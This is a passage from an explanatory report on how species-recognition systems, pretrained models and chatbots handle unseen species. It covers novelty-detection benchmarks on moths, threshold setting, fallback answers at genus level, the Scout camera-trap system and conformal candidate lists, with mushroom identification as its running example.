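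- **Local moths** have records in a region or just outside it but are not in its label set. They stand in for species that nobody has documented in the region yet.
- **Non-local moths** are 4,662 species that occur in Australia. They represent introduced species.
- **Non-moths** are mostly other insects, with some spiders and their relatives. A light trap also attracts these, although the system is not meant to name them.

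In each cell of the table below, the first number is the AUROC of the simple softmax method and the second is the best AUROC of any method.

| Region | Species in label set | Local moths | Non-local moths | Non-moths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern North America | 2,497 | 86.7% / 87.4% | 93.6% / 95.1% | 94.3% / 95.9% |
| Western Europe | 2,603 | 86.0% / 86.0% | 93.2% / 94.8% | 94.5% / 96.5% |
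| Central America | 636 | 86.7% / 90.0% | 88.0% / 94.0% | 89.0% / 92.5% |

Unseen local moths were the hardest to detect in every region, as the results for birds and insects would suggest. In north-eastern North America, 75 percent of the unseen local species share a genus with a species in the label set, compared with 12 percent of the Australian species. A test that uses only exotic species would therefore overestimate how well a detector finds new local species.

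The simple softmax method was hard to improve on. On local moths, no method beat it by more than 0.7 points in North America or by a noticeable margin in Western Europe. The second number in each cell also somewhat overstates what a developer could achieve, because the best method differs from cell to cell and a developer could not know in advance which one to use.

Several more elaborate methods did much worse. Maximum logit reached 73.8 percent on local moths in North America and 70.7 percent in Western Europe, and the energy method did slightly worse than that. One possible reason is that an unseen moth often resembles several known ones, like the third photograph in the invented app. Softmax then splits the probability between them, while the highest score stays high. But maximum logit was better than softmax for BEiT on Danish fungi, so the ranking of methods is not the same for every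 group of organisms.

Some methods were also unreliable across training runs. Repeating the training with the same settings changed the nearest-neighbour method's AUROC on local North American moths from about 77 percent to 39 percent. A value below 50 percent means that unseen species tend to look more familiar to the method than known ones. A developer who tested only one trained network could easily have missed this variation.

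Detectors can also respond to the background instead of the organism. To check for this, Chen and colleagues covered either the moth or the background in some of the Central American photographs. The softmax method's AUROC was 80.0 percent on the original pictures, 76.0 percent with the background covered and 46.6 percent with the moth covered, so the detector depended on the moth. A similar test would be useful for mushrooms, since unfamiliar leaf litter could trigger a flag.

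### When auxiliary species help

Chen and colleagues also provided photographs of auxiliary moth species for training, with 20 per species. They included 8,000 auxiliary species for each of the two northern regions and 4,000 for Central America. These photographs helped most in Central America, where the best method that used them detected local moths with an AUROC of 90.0 percent, compared with 86.8 percent for the best method that only processed a trained classifier's output. The gain was 0.6 points in North America, with no gain in Western Europe. Central America had about 72,000 training photographs of known species, while the other two regions had around a million each. Auxiliary species may therefore be most useful when there are few training photographs of the known species.

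The auxiliary photographs need to resemble the species likely to be missing. When Chen and colleagues replaced the auxiliary moths with pictures of everyday objects and animals, the AUROC on local moths fell from 90.1 to 85.3 percent, slightly below the simple softmax method, while the AUROC on non-moths rose from 91.3 to 93.9 percent. Training on unrelated pictures seems to help a network reject unrelated things, but unseen species that resemble the known ones are harder to detect.

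With the total number of auxiliary photographs fixed at 80,000, detection of local moths also improved when those photographs covered more species. For a developer collecting auxiliary data, covering more species is therefore more useful than having more photographs of each.

The two new methods add a second output layer during training. In NovelBranch, this layer learns the known species plus a single class for all auxiliary species, while in Extended it learns a separate class for each auxiliary species. In both methods, the second layer shares the rest of the network with the ordinary classifier, so learning to recognise the auxiliary moths also changes the embeddings. When the network started from weights pretrained on general images, NovelBranch reached 92.1 percent on local Central American moths and Extended reached 91.2 percent.

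Chen and colleagues ran their most realistic test on the 197 photographs from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. They cover 133 species, of which 59 are probably undescribed (one caption gives 57). The DNA of these moths differs from the closest database match by more than 1.5 percent, a common cut-off for separating sibling species, and in some cases by more than 7 percent.

For this test, each detector's threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged fewer than 5 percent of photographs of known species. Detectors that had done well on the local Central American moths generally also caught more of the Panama moths. Developers rarely have photographs of undescribed species to test on, but described species from nearby seem to be a reasonable substitute. However, 197 photographs from one island are a small sample, and more than half of the species in it already have names.

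### CUBE: a boundary around each known species

*CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) makes more detailed use of auxiliary species. It trains the network to recognise the limits of each known species separately, rather than treating everything unknown as one group.

Each known species has its ordinary score s and a second score e, which the method calls an exit. The chance that a photograph falls outside the species is

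exp(e) / (exp(s) + exp(e))

During training, the method finds the known species that each auxiliary photograph most resembles. It raises the exit scores of those species and lowers the probability that the classifier gives them. For a photograph of a known species, it lowers that species' exit score.

A mushroom app that used this method could use photographs of white *Amanita* species as auxiliary data for the field mushroom. A photograph of a destroying angel might then get a field mushroom score of 4 and a field mushroom exit score of 6. The chance that it is not a field mushroom would be 403.4 / (54.6 + 403.4), or 88 percent. Softmax over the three edible species would still give the field mushroom 94 percent, but the app could reject the name based on the exit score.

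The complete method combines this with other evidence. It stores the average embedding of each auxiliary species and raises the novelty score if a new photograph is closer to one of these averages than to that of the species the classifier chose. It also uses a pretrained image-text model to measure how well the photograph matches the chosen species' scientific classification. An extended version, CUBE-E, also uses the location where the organism was found.

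Tan and colleagues tested the method on the Central American part of *Open-Insect*:

| Method | Local moths | Non-local moths | Non-moths | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network without auxiliary species | 92.9% | 94.7% | 96.7% | 94.8% |
| Extended | 95.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| CUBE | 95.8% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| CUBE-E | 96.0% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 98.4% |

The overall 98.4 percent is the mean for CUBE-E, and the two easier tests raise it. On local moths, the version with location reached 96.0 percent and the version without it reached 95.8 percent. Both are still large improvements on the 90.0 percent in the original Central American comparison.

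Most of this improvement does not come from CUBE's design, since the network already reached 92.9 percent without any auxiliary species. Tan and colleagues used a newer type of network than the original tests did, and larger images (224 by 224 pixels instead of 126 by 126). Teaching the network to avoid confident names for auxiliary species added 2.0 points, and the exits and remaining parts added about one more. The older Extended method, retrained with the newer network, scored less than a point below CUBE.

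The non-local test probably overstates how much location helps to detect introduced species. It consists of species that occur in Australia, and many of the photographs were presumably taken there. If so, their coordinates alone would show that they don't belong to the Central American label set. But if an Australian moth reached Panama, its photographs would have Panamanian coordinates. On the photographs from Panama, adding location lowered the AUROC slightly, from 96.1 to 95.7 percent.

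The Panama results also show how much precision depends on how rare unseen species are. Tan and colleagues report an average precision of 38.8 percent for CUBE, which is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. If they compared the 197 Panama photographs with all 18,163 test photographs of known species, there were 92 known moths for every unseen one. At that ratio, even a detector with an AUROC of 96 percent produces more false alarms than correct flags at many thresholds.

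### Could the same method work for fungi?

Tan and colleagues tested CUBE only on moths, and finding enough auxiliary species would be harder for fungi. The Central American data have 4,000 auxiliary species for 636 known ones, more than six to one. At the same ratio, the 2,829 fungi in the *FungiTastic* label set would need nearly 18,000 auxiliary species. iNaturalist's model had 3,530 fungal taxa from the whole world in May 2024, and some of those also grow in Denmark. Many more fungi would qualify if 20 photographs of each were enough, and a lower ratio might work, but the procedure used for moths would have to be changed for fungi.

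The 2,427 Danish species with fewer than five finds are an obvious source of examples for teaching a system when to reject a name. They have only about three training photographs each, but the moth results suggest that the number of species matters more than the number of photographs of each. Developers would have to choose between using these species this way and including them in the label set, where the system would recognise many of them poorly. For a rare poisonous lookalike of an edible mushroom, teaching the system to reject the edible name may be more useful than teaching it to name the poisonous species.

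Photographs of related foreign species are another source, but their names are often uncertain, and a photograph labelled as a foreign species may show one in the Danish label set. Training would then teach the network to reject a mushroom it should recognise. Moths have this problem too, but it is probably worse for fungi because many species look alike and few photographs have DNA to confirm the identification.

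Auxiliary species also cannot help when a photograph does not show the distinguishing feature, such as the sac of a destroying angel photographed from above. The groups with the most undescribed species also tend to have the fewest photographed relatives, so the boundaries would be least reliable in the groups where users need them most.

### How to set the threshold, and why it drifts

Developers can set a threshold without any photographs of unseen species. They compute novelty scores for photographs of known species that they did not use for training, then sort the scores from lowest to highest. With 1,000 such photographs, a threshold between the 950th and 951st scores flags the highest 5 percent. This sets the false alarm rate at about 5 percent for photographs like those in the sample, but it doesn't show how many unseen species the detector will catch.

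The false-alarm rate changes if users photograph a different mix of known species. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 3 percent of the photographs of common species and 23 percent of those of rare ones, which the network knows less well. If rare species make up 10 percent of the sample, the overall rate is

0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%

After a wet September, rare species might make up 40 percent of photographs. The false alarm rate would then be 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 23%, or 11 percent, more than twice what it was before, even though the network and the threshold are unchanged.

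The share of unseen species that a detector catches also depends on which unseen species turn up. In the plankton study by Chen, Huang and colleagues, the same cut-off of 0.90 missed 24 percent of the images of unseen organisms in one collection and 50 percent in another. A cut-off that works well at one site may therefore work much worse at another.

The meaning of a given novelty score also depends on how common unseen species are. Suppose a certain score is four times as frequent among photographs of unseen species as among those of known ones. If 5 percent of all photographs show unseen species, the chance that a photograph with this score does so is

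(4 × 5) / (4 × 5 + 95) = 17%

If 20 percent of photographs show unseen species, the chance that this one does is 80 / (80 + 80), or 50 percent. An app meant to flag every photograph with at least a one-in-four chance should therefore flag this one in the second region but not in the first. If it uses the same threshold everywhere, it will flag too many photographs in some places and too few in others.

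Separate thresholds for each species would reduce the effect of a changing mix, but rare species have too few photographs for this. Developers need at least a few dozen photographs of a species to find the score that only 5 percent of them exceed. With five photographs, 5 percent is a quarter of a photograph. Developers could instead group rare species by genus or by number of training photographs and set one threshold per group.

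Developers also need to reset the threshold whenever they release a new model, since retraining changes the scores. Recent finds with confirmed names are the best data for this because they reflect what people are photographing now. But confirmed finds mostly show species that someone could identify, so developers can estimate how many unseen species the detector misses only if experts also review a random sample of unflagged finds.

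## Do large pretrained models and chatbots recognise species that specialist systems lack?

Large pretrained models cover many more species than a typical species-recognition system, but mostly ones that are already well documented. BioCLIP 2 was trained on images of about 868,000 species, while iNaturalist's model covered 112,613 taxa in January 2026. Chatbots have no fixed list of species and can answer with any name. They are still much worse at naming species than at recognising broad groups, and they cannot give a correct name for a species that has not yet been named.

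### How BioCLIP 2 matches a photograph to a name

An ordinary classifier has separate weights for each species, so adding a species means training new weights. BioCLIP 2 avoids this by using two networks. One turns a photograph into an embedding of 768 numbers, and the other turns a written name into an embedding of the same length. The name can be a common name, a scientific name or the full classification down to species.

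Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *BioCLIP 2*, trained the two networks so that a photograph's embedding lies close to that of its name and far from those of other names. For a photograph with embedding z and a correct name with embedding c, the loss is

loss = −log( exp(z·c / τ) / (exp(z·c₁ / τ) + … + exp(z·cₙ / τ)) )

The product z·c is larger when the two embeddings are more similar. The embeddings c₁ to cₙ represent all the names being compared, including the correct one, and τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. This is softmax again, with similarities to names as the scores.

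A developer can build a mushroom identification app by giving a pretrained model a list of candidate names. The software picks the name whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. The developer can add another species, such as the destroying angel, just by typing its name. Researchers call this zero-shot naming because it needs no labelled photographs for the task.

But the software still chooses from a list. If the destroying angel is not on it, the software picks the most similar name that is, just as a closed-set classifier would. Listing every known name doesn't solve the problem, because more names create more chances of confusion. In camera-trap tests by Jeon and colleagues, a longer list cut the accuracy of BioCLIP 2, used without further training, by more than half.

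A typed name also works best if the training data included photographs labelled with that name. Otherwise the model has only the species' taxonomic classification to use. *BioCLIP* (2023), which presents the first version of the model, argues that this hierarchy helps with new taxa even when there are few or no photographs of them. For a newly described *Amanita*, the genus name should put the full name's embedding near those of its relatives. But the second part of a scientific name often honours a person or a place instead of describing the species' appearance, so the model might get the genus right but would have little basis for choosing the species.

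The alternative is to compare new finds with prototypes made from a few confirmed photographs, as in the competition on rare fungi. The method works without a formal name, so a label such as "unnamed webcap from Funen" would be enough.

### What BioCLIP 2 learned from

The training collection has 214 million images of 952,257 taxa. About 868,000 of these taxa have a species name, equal to about 41 percent of the 2.14 million described species. The collection includes 55,085 fungal taxa, equal to about a third of the 165,000 accepted fungal species, while iNaturalist's model had 3,530 in May 2024.

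Much of this breadth comes from museums. Three large natural history museums, in London, Paris and the Netherlands, supplied over 101,000 taxa that no other publisher had contributed to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility. iNaturalist supplied about 82,000 such taxa, although it contributed nine times as many images. For fungi, a museum image usually shows a dried specimen, sometimes beside its envelope, so a species can be in the collection without any image of the living fungus as a walker would see it. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the number of images per taxon is very uneven.

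BioCLIP 2 is still a large improvement on the first BioCLIP. Using names alone, it was 83.8 percent accurate on a fungus test, compared with 40.9 percent for the earlier model. Guessing would be right 4 percent of the time, which implies about 25 candidate names, so the test is far easier than telling apart the thousands of species in the Danish data.

On a test of species that are rare in nature, BioCLIP 2 scored 76.8 percent and the old model 37.1 percent when given the species' names. When given reference photographs instead, BioCLIP 2 scored 59.5 percent with one per species and 77.2 percent with five, so a typed name was about as useful as five photographs.

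This result does not apply to unseen species, because Gu and colleagues removed the test images from the training data but not other photographs of the same species. The name helped the model as much as five photographs did, presumably because the model had already learned from pictures labelled with that name.

A model may still be able to sort photographs of unnamed species into groups. Gu and colleagues tested this on pressed plants, some with labels and some from species treated as unknown. They gave the sorting software the total number of species, and it grouped the specimens by their embeddings. It assigned 48.6 percent of the specimens correctly with embeddings from BioCLIP 2, 26.8 percent with those from the first BioCLIP and 28.1 percent with those from DINOv2.

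Grouping of this kind could help a taxonomist find specimens that belong together. But the task would be harder in practice, because nobody knows in advance how many species a wood contains. The training data also included 51.8 million museum images, which may have covered some of the "unknown" plant species.

### Why chatbots are better at broad groups than at species

A vision-language model answers in words and does not need to be given a list of species. It usually contains an image network similar to the one in BioCLIP 2, a connecting layer, and a language model that writes the answer piece by piece.

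*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open-weight vision-language models, which anyone can download and run, on a collection called Bio-VQA. The largest had 38 billion parameters. The models had to name the organism in each of 100,000 images at several levels of classification. The images came from BioCLIP 2's training collection and covered 3,403 species in ten groups of organisms.

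| Level | Average of 18 models | BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 72.5% | 92.5% |
| Class | 54.5% | 87.4% |
| Order | 54.1% | 82.1% |
| Family | 38.2% | 77.5% |
| Genus | 24.7% | 69.1% |
| Scientific name of the species | 12.3% | 54.4% |

The phylum score is less impressive than it looks because half of the images show chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates. A model could score 50 percent by always answering "Chordata", and three of the 18 models scored lower than that. At species level, always giving the most common answer would almost never be right, so the 12.3 percent reflects some knowledge of species.

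The best general model named 26.9 percent of the species correctly, about half of BioCLIP 2's score. Rayeed and colleagues treat the BioCLIP 2 figure as an optimistic upper limit, because it had trained on the collection the test images came from and chose from a closed list, whereas the general models had to produce the name themselves. Even with these advantages, BioCLIP 2 was wrong almost half the time when choosing from its full list of names.

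Larger models improved mainly at coarse taxonomic levels. In one family of models, increasing the size from 8 to 38 billion parameters added 18.7 points at class level but only 6.5 points for the scientific name.

Giving the models options helped far more. Rayeed and colleagues found that the models gave the right common name 3.9 percent of the time without options and 64.5 percent of the time with four options for the same images. They conclude that the models can recognise names they cannot recall. That is probably part of the explanation, but the three wrong options were random members of the same class, and a model can often rule out a duck and an owl without knowing which warbler it is looking at. A choice between four white mushrooms would be much harder. Many species also have several common names, so an answer to the open question could be marked wrong even if it named the right species.

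In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) found another sign that vision-language models lose knowledge between processing an image and giving an answer. They compared the models with the image networks inside them, using five-way choices between similar flowers, pets, dishes and everyday objects. Molmo scored 68.4 percent, while its image network alone scored 86.7 percent with the same options. The best model they tested was still 4.6 points behind its image network.

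In Ghosh and colleagues' training experiments, a better image network raised accuracy on these fine distinctions by 4.5 points, but on general question answering by only 1.2 points. A model can therefore improve at most of what people use chatbots for without improving much at naming species. They tested only fairly small models, so the size of the gap may be quite different in the largest chatbots.

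Models that answer freely can also invent species, which a system limited to a checked list cannot do. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) tested four small models on 96 species, and 5.9 to 9.6 percent of the open answers were properly formed names of species that do not exist. An app can catch these by looking up each answer in a checklist, but the lookup won't catch the more common error of naming a real but different species.

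### Tests of the leading chatbots

The largest commercial models are better, but few public tests measure how well they identify species. *RealBirdID* (2026) asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro "What is the species of this bird?" For photographs that show enough to identify the species, GPT-5 was right 21.5 percent of the time and Gemini 21.4 percent. Both named the correct genus for about 67 percent of these photographs. Newer models have since replaced both.

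For rare fungi, the only comparison is older and used cheap models. In *Transfer Learning and Mixup for Fine-Grained Few-Shot Fungi Classification*, Tam, Gustineli and Miyaguchi (2025) tested four such models in the 2025 competition on Danish species that had one to four finds in the training data. They asked each model to rank the possible families, then the genera within the top-ranked families, then the species within the top-ranked genera. The correct species was among the first five names for 3 to 14 percent of the finds. The team's own classifier reached 47 percent, and the winner of the competition reached 79 percent.

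The procedure may have worsened the chatbots' results, because a species could no longer be chosen once its family was eliminated in the first step. Tam and colleagues also chose the models partly for their price. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

In autumn 2026, the company Quesma tested those models on 1,040 photographs from *FungiTastic* of 55 edible and poisonous mushrooms that grow in Poland and elsewhere in Europe. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest with 65 percent, then GPT-6 Astra with 54 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 with 51 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 44 percent, less than the much cheaper GLM-5.3 Flash with 47 percent.

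The order is surprising because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are stronger than Gemini 3.8 Flash at most other tasks, but it fits the finding by Ghosh and colleagues that making fine visual distinctions is a separate ability. A chatbot chosen for its skill at mathematics or programming may well be worse than others at identifying mushrooms.

Specialist systems still seem to be ahead. Picek and colleagues' best ordinary classifier correctly identified 75 percent of its test photographs from among 2,829 species. The gap is only a rough indication, because the two tests used different photographs and the classifier had trained on earlier finds from the same atlas. But the chatbots were tested on an easier selection of species, mostly mushrooms that pickers know, and some of the photographs may have been in their training data, since they are public.

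Quesma's test also provides little evidence about rare or unseen species. All 55 mushrooms are in the *FungiTastic* collection, and a chatbot's score for naming them does not show how it responds to a mushroom it has never seen.

### Why abstention needs two scores

Unlike a plain closed-set classifier, a chatbot can say that it does not know. In *TerraIncognita*, Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues (2025) measured how well 12 models used this option. They showed each model 200 images of 100 known insect species from iNaturalist, and 237 images of insects from light traps in Central and South America. They call the light-trap insects novel, meaning that the models had probably seen few or no labelled pictures of them. Some may be undescribed, but nobody has established that.

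The model was instructed to give the order, family, genus and species, and to answer "Unknown" wherever it was unsure. For a known insect, an answer counted as correct if it gave any species name at all. For a novel insect, the model normally had to abstain to be counted correct. The last column below is the unweighted average of the two scores.

| Model | Names a species when the insect is known | Correct on novel insects | Average |
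|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 87.8% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0% | 58.7% | 49.3% |
| o3 | 31.5% | 80.2% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.0% | 67.9% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.0% | 55.3% | 58.1% |

Claude 3 Opus tied with two other models for the best score on novel insects, but it never named a species for any of the known insects. Its score therefore doesn't show that it can tell novel insects from known ones, since a program that always printed "Unknown" would score as well on the novel insects.

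The three leaders all score 87.76 percent, which is probably the score a model would get if it never named a species. Such a model would fall short of 100 percent because experts had identified 12 of the novel species, and for those a name was presumably the right answer.

A model that named a species for a random half of the images would score about 50 percent on both groups. Seven of the 12 models averaged less than that, and the best was only eight points above it. Chiranjeevi and colleagues also report a combined F1 score, but it partly hides the problem. Claude 3 Opus scores 64.5 percent on it and the best model 73.7 percent.

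Neither score measures whether the species name was correct. GPT-4.1 named a species for 61 percent of the known insects, but its F1 score for the species names was 0.0 percent. No model scored above 3 percent. A useful test would therefore measure how many known species a model names correctly, how many it names wrongly, and how often it abstains on novel ones.

A chatbot's explanation is not a reliable check either. An entomologist reviewed about 20 of the answers in detail. In one, a model named the moth *Rivula propinqualis*, citing its straw-yellow colour and resting posture. The entomologist at first found this plausible, but then noticed that the wing spots were in the wrong place and that the cited features occur in many unrelated genera. Other answers mentioned body parts that the photograph did not show. A beginner identifying a mushroom would be less likely to notice such mistakes.

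The results for particular models are out of date, because newer models have replaced all of the leading ones in the test. There seems to be no public test of the leading chatbots of late 2026 that measures how often they abstain on unseen species and also checks that they still name known ones. For fungi, there seems to be no such test of any chatbot. Chatbots may have become much better at this since 2025, but people who rely on them to identify mushrooms have no published figure to check.

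### A small camera that learns from a chatbot

Even an imperfect chatbot may be useful for supplying names to a smaller system. Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan (2026), in *Scout*, built a camera-trap system in which a small model in the camera identifies familiar animals and sends a picture to GPT-5 only when an animal seems unfamiliar.

For each picture, the small model outputs a species from its current list and a score for how likely the animal is to be outside that list. The model learned to produce this score from pictures of other species expected in the area. If the score is 0.5 or more, the camera uploads the picture, and GPT-5 receives it with the place, the time and the list of species already in the system.

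If GPT-5 returns a new name, the system looks it up on iNaturalist and downloads up to 250 photographs. It cuts out the animals and pastes them onto empty pictures from the same camera, so the new training images have the right background and light. It then retrains the small model and sends it back to the camera. In one example, the camera recognised the new species by itself six hours later.

Rastikerdar and colleagues tested the system on recorded pictures from 30 camera locations in the Serengeti, in Nkhotakota in Malawi, and in New Hampshire. The model started with each region's ten most common species. The published accuracies suggest that these species made up roughly 90 to 98 percent of the pictures, so encounter coverage was high from the start. The next table gives accuracy on the other species.

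| System | Serengeti | Nkhotakota | New Hampshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six systems with a fixed list | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scout | 55.5% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 for every picture | 65.1% | 63.8% | 56.5% |
| BioCLIP 2 | 47.8% | 36.0% | 60.1% |
| SpeciesNet | 84.2% | 44.0% | 78.2% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model limited to ten names cannot output any other. Scout scored within 3 to 10 points of what was achieved by sending every picture to GPT-5, while the camera used 59 to 71 percent less energy.

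SpeciesNet had the best results in two regions, but its training data included pictures from the Serengeti and possibly from New Hampshire. In Nkhotakota, which was new to it, it recognised only 44 percent of these animals, even though all the species were on its list. Including a species in the list is therefore not enough to ensure that a model recognises it in pictures from an unfamiliar place. Scout uses local backgrounds to address this problem.

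The system often misses the species that appear least. In New Hampshire, the species it discovered appeared 20 times on average and those it missed only 3 times. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the camera flags an unfamiliar animal 20 percent of the time. The chance of at least one flag in n appearances is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

The calculated chance is 99 percent for 20 appearances and 49 percent for three. The real chance for a rare species can be lower because appearances are not independent. An animal that closely resembles a familiar one may be misidentified with high confidence every time.

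GPT-5's errors can also carry over into the camera's small model. GPT-5 was wrong on about 35 to 44 percent of the pictures of these additional species. If it wrongly names another real species, Scout downloads photographs of that species and trains the small model on them.

The approach depends on other people having documented the species well. All the animals in the test have names and are large enough to trigger a camera. iNaturalist has far more photographs of many of them than Scout needs, but many Danish fungi have only a handful of photographed finds. A mushroom version of Scout could quickly add a common species that its developers had left out, but it would find hardly any pictures to train on for many rare ones. If someone photographed the unnamed webcap from Funen, GPT-5 could at best name the genus. If it gave the name of another webcap instead, the system would learn to repeat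 the mistake.

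## What can a system usefully answer when it cannot name the species?

A system that cannot name the species can give a genus or family, list several candidates, ask for more evidence, or give no name and refer the find to an expert. The table shows how each answer might look for a white mushroom with gills.

| Answer | Example | What the user learns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genus or family | "An *Agaricus*" | Which group to look up | Less detail, and the group may be wrong |
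| Candidate species | "Field mushroom, horse mushroom or yellow stainer" | Which names to compare | The user has to choose, and the true name may be missing |
| Request for evidence | "Photograph the base of the stem" | What to check next | Time, and sometimes a second trip |
| No name, with referral | "Not identified. Send it to an expert?" | That the app could not identify it | An expert's time, and a delay |

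### Adding up probabilities

A system may be unsure of the species but fairly sure of the genus. It calculates the probability of a genus by adding up the probabilities of all the species in that genus that are in its label set. It can do the same for families, orders and classes. The system starts with the most likely species and moves up the classification until the total passes a threshold.

Suppose an app can recognise six mushroom species. For one photograph it gives 38 percent to the field mushroom, 30 to the horse mushroom, 14 to the yellow stainer, 8 to the parasol mushroom, 6 to the fairy ring champignon and 4 to the penny bun. The first three belong to the genus *Agaricus*.

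| Level | Name | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Field mushroom | 38 | 38% |
| Genus | *Agaricus* | 38 + 30 + 14 | 82% |
| Family | Agaricaceae | 82 + 8 | 90% |
| Order | Agaricales | 90 + 6 | 96% |
| Class | Agaricomycetes | 96 + 4 | 100% |

With a confidence threshold of 65 percent, the app answers with the genus *Agaricus*. With a threshold of 95 percent, it answers with the order Agaricales, which is more likely to be correct but covers thousands of species. Even knowing the genus is not enough to judge whether the mushroom is edible, because *Agaricus* includes both the edible field mushroom and the poisonous yellow stainer.

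### How SpeciesNet and iNaturalist do it

SpeciesNet runs on Wildlife Insights, a platform for camera-trap pictures. Until 2020, the platform showed a result only if its model gave a species a score above 65 percent. It then began to add up the species scores within broader groups and show the narrowest group, up to class, whose total exceeded 65 percent (Wildlife Insights, 2020). This cut the number of empty results by up to 40 percent.

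The documentation for Google's *SpeciesNet* describes the current procedure but gives no figure for the threshold. A separate detector first looks for animals, people and vehicles. If the picture shows an animal and the user has entered a country, the software checks whether the most likely species occurs there. If the rules exclude it, the software answers with a broader group that they allow. If the species is allowed but its score is too low, the software adds up scores as in the mushroom example. If no group scores well enough, the answer is "animal" when the detector is reasonably sure there is one, and "unknown" otherwise.

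When the best match is a species outside its known range, answering with a broader taxonomic group loses less information than choosing the best-matching local species. When the American bolete reached Poland, an app with this rule could have answered "a bolete" instead of naming a Polish mushroom.

Birch and Morris (2026) report in *Where wild things roam* that SpeciesNet names a species 83 percent of the time and that 94.5 percent of these names are correct. Out of 1,000 animals, about 784 would get the right species, 46 a wrong one, and 170 a broader answer or none. Google designed the procedure to reduce the work of reviewing pictures, but if a project needs species names, someone still has to look at the pictures of those 170 animals. The figures come from camera-trap projects that Google held back from training, and results elsewhere can be worse, as they were in the Scout tests in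 Malawi.

According to iNaturalist's *Vision Model Updates*, some genera and families have been labels in their own right since 2019. iNaturalist also adds up scores to find a group it calls a common ancestor, which it shows above the list of suggestions.

In the discussion *Identification Tool Suggestions* (SummitMetroParks-NaturalResources, 2017), iNaturalist's co-director Scott Loarie reported results from a test on 50,000 photographs. The site could offer a common ancestor for 77 percent of the photographs, and it was right for 93 percent of those. The top species suggestion was right 57 percent of the time. iNaturalist has replaced the model many times since, so these numbers only illustrate how much more reliable a broader answer can be.

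A user in the forum thread *Computer Vision should tell us how sure it is of its suggestions* looked up the scores, out of 100, for three photographs of ants:

| Ant | Group offered | Top suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Probably a bicolored pennant ant | Ants, 99.9 | The genus *Dolichoderus*, 40.2 |
| Red imported fire ant | Ants, 100 | The genus *Forelius*, 50.0 |
| Eastern black carpenter ant | Carpenter ants, 77.9 | Shimmering golden sugar ant, 64.3 |

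In all three cases, the group was right and the top suggestion was wrong. The eight suggestions the user listed for the fire ant did not include its own name. These examples are hand-picked, but they show why a user might do better to accept the group.

A commenter on iNaturalist's *New computer vision model* proposed another rule. If users correct the model's suggestion of a species in more than 50 or 60 percent of cases, the next model should prefer a broader group for that species. This would catch errors that a probability threshold misses, because it relies on users' later corrections.

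Tests that give credit only for the correct species count cautious answers, such as a correct genus, as failures. Campbell, Peacock and Bacon (2023), in *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications*, tested six apps on 38 Irish plants. iNaturalist's first answer was the correct species for only 3.6 percent of flower photographs, the lowest of the six, because it often put a genus first. A second score, out of 8, also gave credit for a correct genus or family and for correct answers lower on the list. iNaturalist averaged 6.5 on this score for flowers, about the same as two other apps and not far below the highest average of 7.8.

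### When the genus is missing too

A broader answer can be correct only if the label set contains a relative of the unseen species. Suppose the photograph in the mushroom example shows a destroying angel, and the app gives the same probabilities as before. The destroying angel belongs to *Amanita*, a genus in a different family from *Agaricus*, and the app's label set has no species from that family. The app gives "*Agaricus*" a probability of 82 percent and "Agaricaceae" 90 percent, but both are wrong. The narrowest correct answer it can give is the order, Agaricales.

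The app cannot answer "*Amanita*" at any threshold, because a group's probability is the sum of its species' probabilities and the label set contains no *Amanita* species. Adding the fly agaric, an *Amanita* with a red cap, would make the answer possible but still unlikely. The white mushroom would still look more like the three *Agaricus* species, so they would get most of the probability.

In *Open-Insect*, even a perfect system could name the genus of at most three quarters of the unseen local moths in north-eastern North America, because the rest belong to genera with no species in the label set.

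Real systems fall short of such limits. Wanigasinghe, Haughland and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*, tested two apps on plants in Alberta, Canada. One of them, Flora Incognita, had not been trained on seven of the species. Its first suggestion belonged to the right genus for 61.5 percent of the photographs of these species, compared with 88.4 percent overall. If the app had always answered with the genus of its first suggestion, it would have been wrong about more than a third of the photographs of unseen species.

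### Candidate lists with a guarantee

The Danish fungus app shows ten names for every photograph, whether it is clear or hopeless. Conformal prediction instead adjusts the length of the list so that it contains the true name in a chosen share of cases, for example 90 percent. The basic method works as follows:

1. The developers set aside photographs with confirmed names that the model did not see in training, say 999 of them.
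2. For each photograph they compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct species. The score is low when the model did well.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 900th as the cutoff. For n photographs, the position is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new photograph, the app computes 1 minus the probability of every species and lists those at or below the cutoff.

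Suppose the 900th score is 0.85. The app then lists every species with a probability of at least 15 percent.

| New photograph | Probabilities | List |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Field mushroom 94%, horse mushroom 4%, yellow stainer 2% | Field mushroom |
| Cap only | Field mushroom 48%, horse mushroom 31%, yellow stainer 16%, others 5% | All three named species |
| Blurred | No species above 12% | Empty |

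An empty list is allowed, and the app could respond by asking for another photograph.

If the new find is like the held-out ones, its true species will be on the list 90 percent of the time. Suppose an expert later identifies the find, so that the score for its true species can be ranked with the 999 others. That score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the first 900. If it is, the true species passed the cutoff and was on the list. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, although a worse model produces longer lists.

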